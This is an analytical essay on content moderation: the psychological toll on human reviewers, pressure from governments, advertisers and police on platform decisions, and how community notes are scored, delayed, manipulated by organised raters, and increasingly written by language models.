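If daily exposure causes the extra distress that Spence and DeMarco found, moving reviewers to one day a week could remove most of it. But about five times as many people would then have to see graphic material to do the same amount of work. Rotation makes sense only if occasional exposure does little harm, which their results suggest but don't prove.

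The evidence on counselling is mixed. Reviewers in the same survey who used the company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, the distress from witnessing other people's suffering, but their general distress was not significantly lower. About 61% said the services made them feel valued or heard. Reviewers who worried about confidentiality were more distressed, whether or not they used the services.

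The largest recent study of prevention, *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025), followed 311 reviewers at the outsourcing company TaskUs who had access to a resilience programme during paid time. The company's own researchers report that average secondary trauma hardly changed over about a year, from 21.1 to 21.2 on a scale of 10 to 50, and that burnout rose slightly.

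That is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and only 131 of the 311 completed the last survey. The published averages imply that the other 180 began with an average trauma score of about 21.8, compared with 20.2 for those who remained. Some of the 180 hadn't worked there long enough for a third survey, but if others left because they were struggling, the final average would not include them.

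Employers could also let reviewers talk about their work. Odongo describes confidentiality agreements that stopped Kenyan reviewers from explaining their symptoms to relatives or therapists. In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, reviewers who had told fewer people about their job tended to have worse depression, though depression may itself make people talk less. Companies can protect users' privacy and still let reviewers tell a therapist what they have seen.

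### Giving the worst material to machines

Software that blocks material automatically can prevent far more exposure than blurring reviewers' screens, as when it blocked most copies of the Christchurch video. EFF criticizes much automated moderation but considers sparing reviewers its main benefit. It also notes that the people who train the models face a similar problem.

A classifier may need thousands of labelled examples to judge millions of posts, so the total amount of material people view should fall. But somebody labelling examples for a violence classifier may see little except violence, while a reviewer's queue also contains spam and jokes. In August 2026, 30 workers in Kenya sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million) over labelling work that was partly for training AI. One worker said that everything on his screen on his first day was sexual, and that he later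 had to label violent and sexual material involving children. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

People who test finished models have a related problem. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes red-teamers, who try to make a model produce harmful content so that its developer can fix the model. They have to record what they saw and try again. Since they invent the requests themselves, they have to imagine the harmful material as well as look at it.

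Reviewers who lose their jobs no longer have to watch graphic videos, but they may lose their income and access to counselling. Telus, a Canadian contractor, laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025 after its contract with Meta ended. In September 2026 a Spanish union asked a court to cancel the layoffs, calling them retaliation. More than half of the workers had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). The main unions had agreed to the layoff terms.

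### Prominent users and advertisers

Companies can also influence reviewers' decisions by giving some users special treatment. Under its cross-check programme, Meta delays removing posts by certain accounts until more senior staff have looked at them. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that it covered at least 5.8 million users. In 2019, the footballer Neymar, who denied a rape accusation, posted nude pictures of his accuser. Cross-check stopped reviewers from removing them for more than a day, and 56 million people saw them.

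A second review is reasonable when a wrongful removal would affect millions of readers, and cross-check helped keep the Pakistani news report about hanging generals online. But in December 2022 the Oversight Board concluded that Meta had designed the programme more to satisfy business interests than to protect human rights, which the company had claimed was its purpose. Decisions took more than five days on average. Posts that the first check had found to break the rules generally stayed up during that time, when most people would see them. Meta didn't measure whether cross-check made its decisions more accurate.

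The Board recommended that Meta choose accounts for their importance to public debate rather than their commercial value, and that it hide the most harmful posts during review. Meta accepted most of the Board's 32 recommendations at least in part.

Advertisers can put pressure on a company without contacting any reviewer. In March 2017, the British government and several large companies stopped advertising on YouTube after The Times found their ads running beside extremist videos. Later that year, YouTube introduced the machine-learning software that preceded its large removals of Syrian war footage. Advertisers were only part of the reason, since governments were also demanding action after terrorist attacks in London and Manchester.

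### The White House and COVID-19 posts

In 2021, White House officials repeatedly pressed Facebook and other platforms to act against posts that discouraged vaccination. That July, President Biden said of the platforms, "They're killing people." His communications director said the White House was reviewing the law that protects platforms from liability for what users post.

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued. A federal judge and an appeals court found that officials had probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In June 2024, in Murthy v. Missouri, the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing to bring the case.

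To obtain an order against future pressure, a plaintiff had to show that an official was likely to pressure a platform into restricting that plaintiff's posts. The majority found too little evidence that such pressure had caused even the past restrictions. Platforms had begun restricting COVID-19 posts before many of the officials' messages, they often used their own judgement, and officials' contacts with them had declined by 2022. The Court did not decide whether officials had broken the law. The three dissenting justices thought that at least one plaintiff could sue and would probably win.

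That August, Mark Zuckerberg wrote to the House Judiciary Committee that officials had "repeatedly pressured" Facebook for months to remove COVID-19 posts, including humour and satire. He called the pressure wrong but accepted that the decisions were Facebook's own. He had reason to emphasise the pressure, because the committee was Republican-led and investigating his company, and an election was ten weeks away.

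Facebook's internal emails are better evidence because employees weren't writing them for Congress. In July 2021 an executive asked why the company had removed claims that the virus was man-made. A colleague replied that the company had been under pressure from the administration and others to do more. But Facebook had banned those claims less than three weeks after Biden took office, so pressure from the "others" may have mattered at least as much.

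Officials argue that they are entitled to inform and persuade. The White House said in response to Zuckerberg's letter that it had encouraged responsible action during a deadly pandemic and that companies should make independent choices. This defence is serious because health agencies have information that platforms need, and a ban on all contact would stop an official from warning a platform about a false claim that could lead to a poisoning.

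A month before the Murthy decision, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled in NRA v. Vullo that officials may criticise speech and try to persuade companies, but may not use threats to suppress it. However, even a polite request may sound like a threat when it comes from somebody who can propose a new law.

### A police request in London

A request can sway reviewers without an open threat. In January 2022, London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review a drill rap track by Chinx (OS), saying it could provoke gang violence. Meta's specialists relied on background from the police in deciding that a reference to an earlier shooting was a veiled threat. Meta removed the track from an Instagram account and from 52 other posts, and its software later removed it another 112 times.

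The Oversight Board overturned the decision that November because it found too little evidence of a credible threat. It also learned that in one year the police had sent platforms and streaming services 286 requests about music, all of them about drill, and that 255 had led to removals.

The best argument for allowing such requests is that the police may have known things about London's gangs that Meta didn't. But that gap in knowledge also meant Meta's staff could not easily check what the police told them. An officer who honestly overestimated the danger could have caused the same removals as one who disliked the music.

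### Pressure on the machine

Software is not subject to the trauma or threats of dismissal that human reviewers can face. But the people who choose its policy, labels and threshold face pressure from the same executives, advertisers and governments.

A company has to send thousands of reviewers new guidance to change what they do, and any of them might object or tell a journalist. An engineer can change a filter's threshold without telling any of them. In the earlier example of a filter that checks a million posts, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 would flag about 9,000 more permitted posts. If the filter deleted flagged posts automatically, these posts would disappear even though the published rules hadn't changed. With an LLM, a company could get a similar result by adding a sentence to the hidden instructions, such as "Treat every mention of a past shooting as a threat."

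Pressure can also make filters more lenient. In January 2025, as Meta was loosening its rules and raising some thresholds, a reporter asked Donald Trump whether the company was responding to his threats against Zuckerberg. "Probably," he said. Meta said it wanted to make fewer mistakes and allow more speech, and it's impossible to tell from the thresholds alone which explanation is true.

One advantage of software is that a company can save every version of a filter's policy and threshold and compare their verdicts later, whereas a reviewer who gives in to pressure may leave no record. Outsiders benefit only if the company publishes the results. After the drill case, the Oversight Board asked Meta to publish data on governments' requests to review posts under the company's own rules. If Meta also published dated changes to its filters, outsiders could check whether a change had followed a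 request.

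## Letting users judge through community notes

Community notes let users, rather than a company's reviewers, decide whether a post needs correcting. Volunteers write short notes with links to sources, and a note appears only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The post stays up whether or not a note appears. Twitter, now X, began testing the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and Meta started its own version in the United States in 2025.

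X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so outsiders can recompute a note's score. That makes it harder for an executive or a government to influence a verdict unnoticed. Meta is much less open. It told the Oversight Board that it planned to publish data comparable to X's, but by November 2026 it offered only a page of recent notes (Mantzarlis, 2026, *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*).

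### How ratings become a score

At first, Birdwatch recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". A large group of like-minded users could therefore push through almost anything. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which predicts how each person will rate each note:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

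A rating of 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful". The overall mean reflects how generous raters are, and leniency reflects how generous this rater is. The last term is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The platform uses only the third term, the note's helpfulness, to decide whether to show the note. In the 2022 version, a note needed a helpfulness of at least 0.40 to be shown.

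In this invented example, 36 left-wing raters (viewpoint −1) and 4 right-wing raters (viewpoint +1) judge two notes. The overall mean is 0.3, and every rater's leniency is zero.

| | Left-wing raters who found it helpful | Right-wing raters who found it helpful | All raters | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 36 of 36 | 0 of 4 | 90% | −0.5 | 0.20 |
| Note B | 27 of 36 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 0 | 0.45 |

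For note A, the formula correctly predicts ratings of 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 from left-wing raters and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 from right-wing ones. The note's viewpoint accounts for the whole difference between the two sides. In this simple case, a note's helpfulness is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus the overall mean, so it makes no difference that left-wing raters outnumber the others nine to one. The new rule rejects note A and recommends note B, whereas the old rule would have done the opposite.

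The real program estimates all these numbers at once, adjusting them until its predictions are close to the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on helpfulness was five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoints, so the program attributes a pattern of ratings to viewpoints where it can. Wojcik and colleagues chose this weighting because they would rather miss a good note than show a bad one.

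After a first run, the program drops raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, along with people who have written too many poor notes. It then recalculates everything. In the original data, this filtering removed about half the raters. It should exclude careless and hostile users, but it could also exclude someone who was right when most others were wrong.

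The program infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, without labels showing who is left-wing. On X, the inferred viewpoints align closely with political ideology.

### Agreement and accuracy

This method aims for judge-independence, one of the three meanings of "objective", because its verdict depends on agreement between people with different politics. The formula doesn't measure whether a note is true, so note A might be an accurate correction that right-wing raters dislike, and note B might repeat a mistake that both sides believe.

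Wojcik and colleagues also wanted notes to be "objectively informative", meaning that reading a note makes people less likely to agree with a misleading claim. In their survey, people who saw notes the program had selected were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's main claim, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. This is good evidence that the notes persuade people in both parties. But a convincing false note could also reduce belief in a true post, so the test is valid only if the notes are accurate.

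The best evidence on the accuracy of community notes comes from a 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA, in which Matthew Allen and colleagues checked 205 of X's notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. Good medical sources on vaccines are easy to find, so the figure may not hold for notes about a war or an election.

A note can also be accurate without fact-checking anything. Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed in the month before the US midterm elections of November 2026. About a quarter concerned US politics, and some debunked politicians' claims, but many offered unnecessary context or opinions.

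X's rules also prevent it from displaying notes that confirm a post is true, though contributors can write them. Wack and Warren found 2,981 such notes on posts that users had asked Grok to check. Readers therefore can't tell whether a post without a note is accurate or whether nobody has dealt with it.

### Less sharing, but late

Notes reduced sharing in experiments where Twitter randomly showed them to some users and hid them from others. Users who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the post, according to Wojcik and colleagues, all of whom worked at Twitter.

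Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked about 40,000 posts for which users had proposed notes. For each post that received a visible note, they estimated what would have happened without one by combining similar posts without a visible note. After a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46% and views by about 14%. Over a post's whole life, including the time before the note appeared, reposts fell by less than 12% and views by less than 6%.

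The difference is mostly due to delay. If a note cuts later reposts by 46% but total reposts by only 12%, about three-quarters of the reposts must have happened before it appeared. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026) cites studies that found average delays of 26 hours and nearly 66 hours. Grok usually answers sooner, but Bobek and colleagues found that its replies rarely reach many people.

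The platform could show notes earlier by requiring fewer ratings or a lower score. That would reduce the delay but let through more bad notes, the same trade-off a company faces when it sets a filter's threshold.

### Why divisive claims often go uncorrected

Most proposed notes never appear. Between January 2021 and January 2025, X displayed 8.3% of proposed notes, and 87.7% remained in the category "needs more ratings", according to research cited by the Oversight Board. Meta reported in September 2025 that it had published about 6%.

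Many of the unpublished notes may not be worth showing, since volunteers propose notes that are wrong, badly written or unnecessary. But the Board also cites a study of misleading posts on X for which someone had written an accurate note, and in 74% of those cases users never saw the note.

The scoring formula makes this more likely when a claim divides people, so strong partisans can block corrections to the claims they are most likely to be wrong about. Even if every left-wing rater in the example likes an accurate note about a Republican politician, the note reaches 0.40 only when 40% of right-wing raters like it too. That should be achievable if the note corrects the date of a photograph, but it is much harder if the note contradicts something the politician's supporters care about, such as whether an election was stolen.

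Some evidence fits this explanation. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, told the Board that well-sourced notes on politically charged events often went unpublished. The Board also heard that roughly half of notes concerned "soft news" such as culture and lifestyle. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reported that before the 2026 midterms, NewsGuard found no visible note on 93.1% of the false election posts it examined on X, and only 13 had one. These figures don't show how many of the posts without a visible note had a good note that raters rejected and how many had no note at all.

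Defenders can reply that the system is meant to withhold contested notes, because a note that half the public regards as propaganda may correct few people and could make readers distrust other notes. This is a fair defence of withholding any particular note, but a weaker defence of relying on notes alone, because some false claims are both divisive and dangerous. Community notes produce no public verdict when the two sides disagree, whereas averaging the ratings of a politically balanced crowd can at least give every article a score.

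### Organised raters

Requiring agreement means one side can fairly easily block an accurate note, though it would struggle to get a misleading one displayed. In the example, three of four right-wing raters approved note B. If a fifth rated it unhelpful, approval on that side would drop to 60% and the note's score to 0.375, below the threshold. Real notes usually have more raters on each side, so an attacker would need more accounts. The Oversight Board cites research finding that bad raters could suppress chosen notes if they made up 5% to 20% of all raters.

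People have organised campaigns to vote notes down. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, reported in the Columbia Journalism Review on a note correcting a false story that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine. Raters approved the note as "helpful" within about three hours. The account behind the story then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its channel on the messaging app Telegram to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its "helpful" status. The Tow Center found at least 20 similar appeals by that channel and another. Notes also lose their status through ordinary rating, so the timing suggests that the campaign worked but doesn't prove it.

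Meta says it admits contributors gradually and at random, requires their accounts to be at least six months old, and has detected no organised manipulation. However, its notes stay open to new ratings for two weeks after they appear, which gives a coordinated group time to get one removed.

### Notes written by language models

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose notes, which human volunteers then rate. In principle, this could add notes to more posts, and sooner, because a program can research thousands of posts a day.

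Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own note-writing program on X between November 2025 and January 2026. It used two models, Grok-4-fast to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to decide whether to write a note and to draft it. The program skipped 29% of posts as unlikely to mislead anyone and 7% for lack of evidence. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

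Raters across the political spectrum scored the LLM's notes higher than those written by people, but the difference on a scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters and only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. The LLM cited Reuters, the BBC and CNN more often than people did. Conservatives' distrust of such outlets might explain part of the difference between the groups, although the study did not test this.

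Yet X displayed only 13.07% of the LLM's notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones, partly because the LLM could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, while a person could start at once. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes were written first. The LLM's notes received a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for human notes, and the scoring program's penalty keeps a note's score close to zero until it has plenty of ratings.

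For a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a given post. The LLM's notes then scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18. Slightly more of the LLM's notes would have qualified for display, 2.4% against 1.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study therefore gives good evidence that people liked the LLM's notes somewhat more, but much weaker evidence that more of them would appear given equal time.

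It also doesn't show that the LLM was more accurate. Raters who criticised a note could say why, and they called the LLM's notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% and 22.6%). The LLM's advantage was better sources and less argumentative language. Its main weakness was that raters more often thought its notes unnecessary (36.6%, compared with 25.7% for human notes), often because it had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

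Other AI note-writers have made factual mistakes. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a bot called Zesty Walnut Grackle, whose note wrongly dated an MSNBC video of an October 2025 protest in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that he later deleted. Another AI note, which raters also rejected, wrongly placed a September 2025 event after the end of Donald Trump's presidency, apparently because the bot lacked information about his second term.

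Human raters caught these errors, but in the Boston case that didn't prevent the harm. Raters may find it harder to keep up as the number of AI notes grows. In November 2025, eight bots wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day, according to CJR. By May 2026, eight bots were writing half of X's notes, Indicator reported. Their developers choose the models, sources and instructions, so a few people now have a large influence on which posts get a note. The Oversight Board also worries that similar models will produce similar notes and crowd out minority views. Meta lets contributors get help from AI but requires a person to submit each note.

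### Meta's replacement of fact-checkers

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and introduce community notes. Mark Zuckerberg said that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased". Research cited by Wojcik and colleagues found that about 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers favoured one side. However, some people who distrust fact-checkers evidently still want to see their verdicts. In a survey of nearly 1,000 Americans described in Just Security's *The Meta Oversight Board’s Advisory Opinion on Global Community Notes Rollout*, 63% of Republicans supported putting "false information" labels on posts that independent fact-checkers had identified.

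When a fact-checker rated a post false, Meta showed it to fewer people, and repeated offences could lead to further penalties. A community note has no such consequences, so a wrong note does less harm than a wrong fact-check, but a correct note is also less effective. Notes can also cover opinions and politicians' posts, which Meta had exempted from fact-checking.

Meta points to the programme's size. By September 2026 it had 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 published notes, and over 200 million Americans saw a note in July. Mündges (2026) objects in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that these numbers are weak evidence of effectiveness. There was about one published note for every 28 contributors.

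Meta also says it labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the old US programme, but this comparison probably leaves out the copies its software used to label automatically. Meta publishes about 240 notes a day, whereas in the European Union, where fact-checking continued, Facebook reduced the reach of about 50,000 posts a day after fact-checks in the first half of 2025.

Volunteers also choose different subjects. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at Instagram posts that the news agency AFP had fact-checked for its American service since April 2025. Only 3.0% had a note, compared with 20.5% of such posts on X. The Instagram posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines. Meta replied that its programme was newer than X's and needed time.

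Notes may also get worse if fact-checkers lose Meta's funding, because volunteers cite their work. The Oversight Board says fact-checkers are among the most-cited sources in X's published notes. Volunteers appear less dependent on them in Li and Bakker's sample, where 0.7% of human notes cite the fact-checking site Snopes and 18.7% cite X itself. But a volunteer may learn from a fact-check without linking to it.

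### Taking notes to other countries

Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries it should leave out if it expanded the programme. The Board neither endorsed nor opposed expansion. It recommended that Meta:

- leave out countries with repressive governments and weak civil societies until it can show that it protects contributors' identities;
- leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks until data show that its safeguards work;
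- stay out of countries in a crisis or a long conflict;
- avoid launching before or during a major election if its safeguards can't contain serious risks to political institutions;
- wait where it can't support the languages people use;
- leave out countries with persistent obstacles to internet access;
- take extreme care where the divisions that drive violence don't fall along a single line.

The last condition follows from the formula, which gives each rater one number for viewpoint. The program picks whichever division best explains the ratings. An expert told the Board that this division might be over people's opinion of a football star instead of their politics. If two rival parties share a prejudice against a minority, their supporters could agree on a false note about that minority, and the program would count this as agreement across a divide. Experts said the program could in principle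 handle several divisions at once.

The Board relied largely on research about X, because Meta gave it only limited, confidential figures about its programme. The Board's conditions are therefore precautions, and Meta's data might show that some are unnecessary. The writers at Just Security, who had given evidence to the Board, expected some free-speech advocates to object that fact-checking is paternalistic and that notes are more democratic. Their own main worry was that the Board's opinion isn't binding.

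In June 2026, Meta's *Community Notes PAO* said that the company was "implementing in part" the recommendation to report on its criteria for choosing countries. In September, Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries, as a step towards ending fact-checking there. They include Nicaragua, whose government has jailed and exiled many of its critics. Including Nicaragua is hard to reconcile with the Board's first condition unless Meta has unpublished evidence about contributors' safety.

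The Board responded by urging Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checkers, asked for a combination of the two in its response to the March opinion. Meta pays many fact-checkers, so they have a financial interest in this advice, but it also fits the evidence. Fact-checkers can investigate a divisive claim without waiting for partisans to agree, and volunteers can cover posts that fact-checkers never reach.

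### Why terrorist propaganda needs a different method

A community note adds information to a post that stays visible. This suits a disputed fact, such as how many ballots were found in the trash, because readers can see both the claim and the correction. A recruitment film or a bomb manual may contain no false claim to correct, and a note will not deter someone who wants to join the group or build the bomb.

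Speed matters even more when an attacker livestreams a murder, because platforms aim to stop copies within minutes. Software can do that by matching hashes, but a note that arrived a day later and reduced further views by 14% would leave most of the harm in place. Volunteers would also have to watch the video to rate the note, without the training or counselling that a paid reviewer might have. Meta says that notes do not replace its moderation, and it still removes terrorist material and false claims likely to contribute to imminent physical harm.

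False rumours about an attack are a harder case, because they are factual claims that can lead to violence within hours. After a 17-year-old killed three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024, false stories about his identity helped set off riots. The Oversight Board cites an analysis of five prominent accounts that spread false information at the time. Only one of the 1,060 posts they published at the height of the riots received a note. The British think tank Demos concluded that notes had failed to mitigate the false information fuelling the crisis, according to VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*. Notes suited those rumours, since police could rule out the false identities, but the notes would have had to appear before the crowds gathered.
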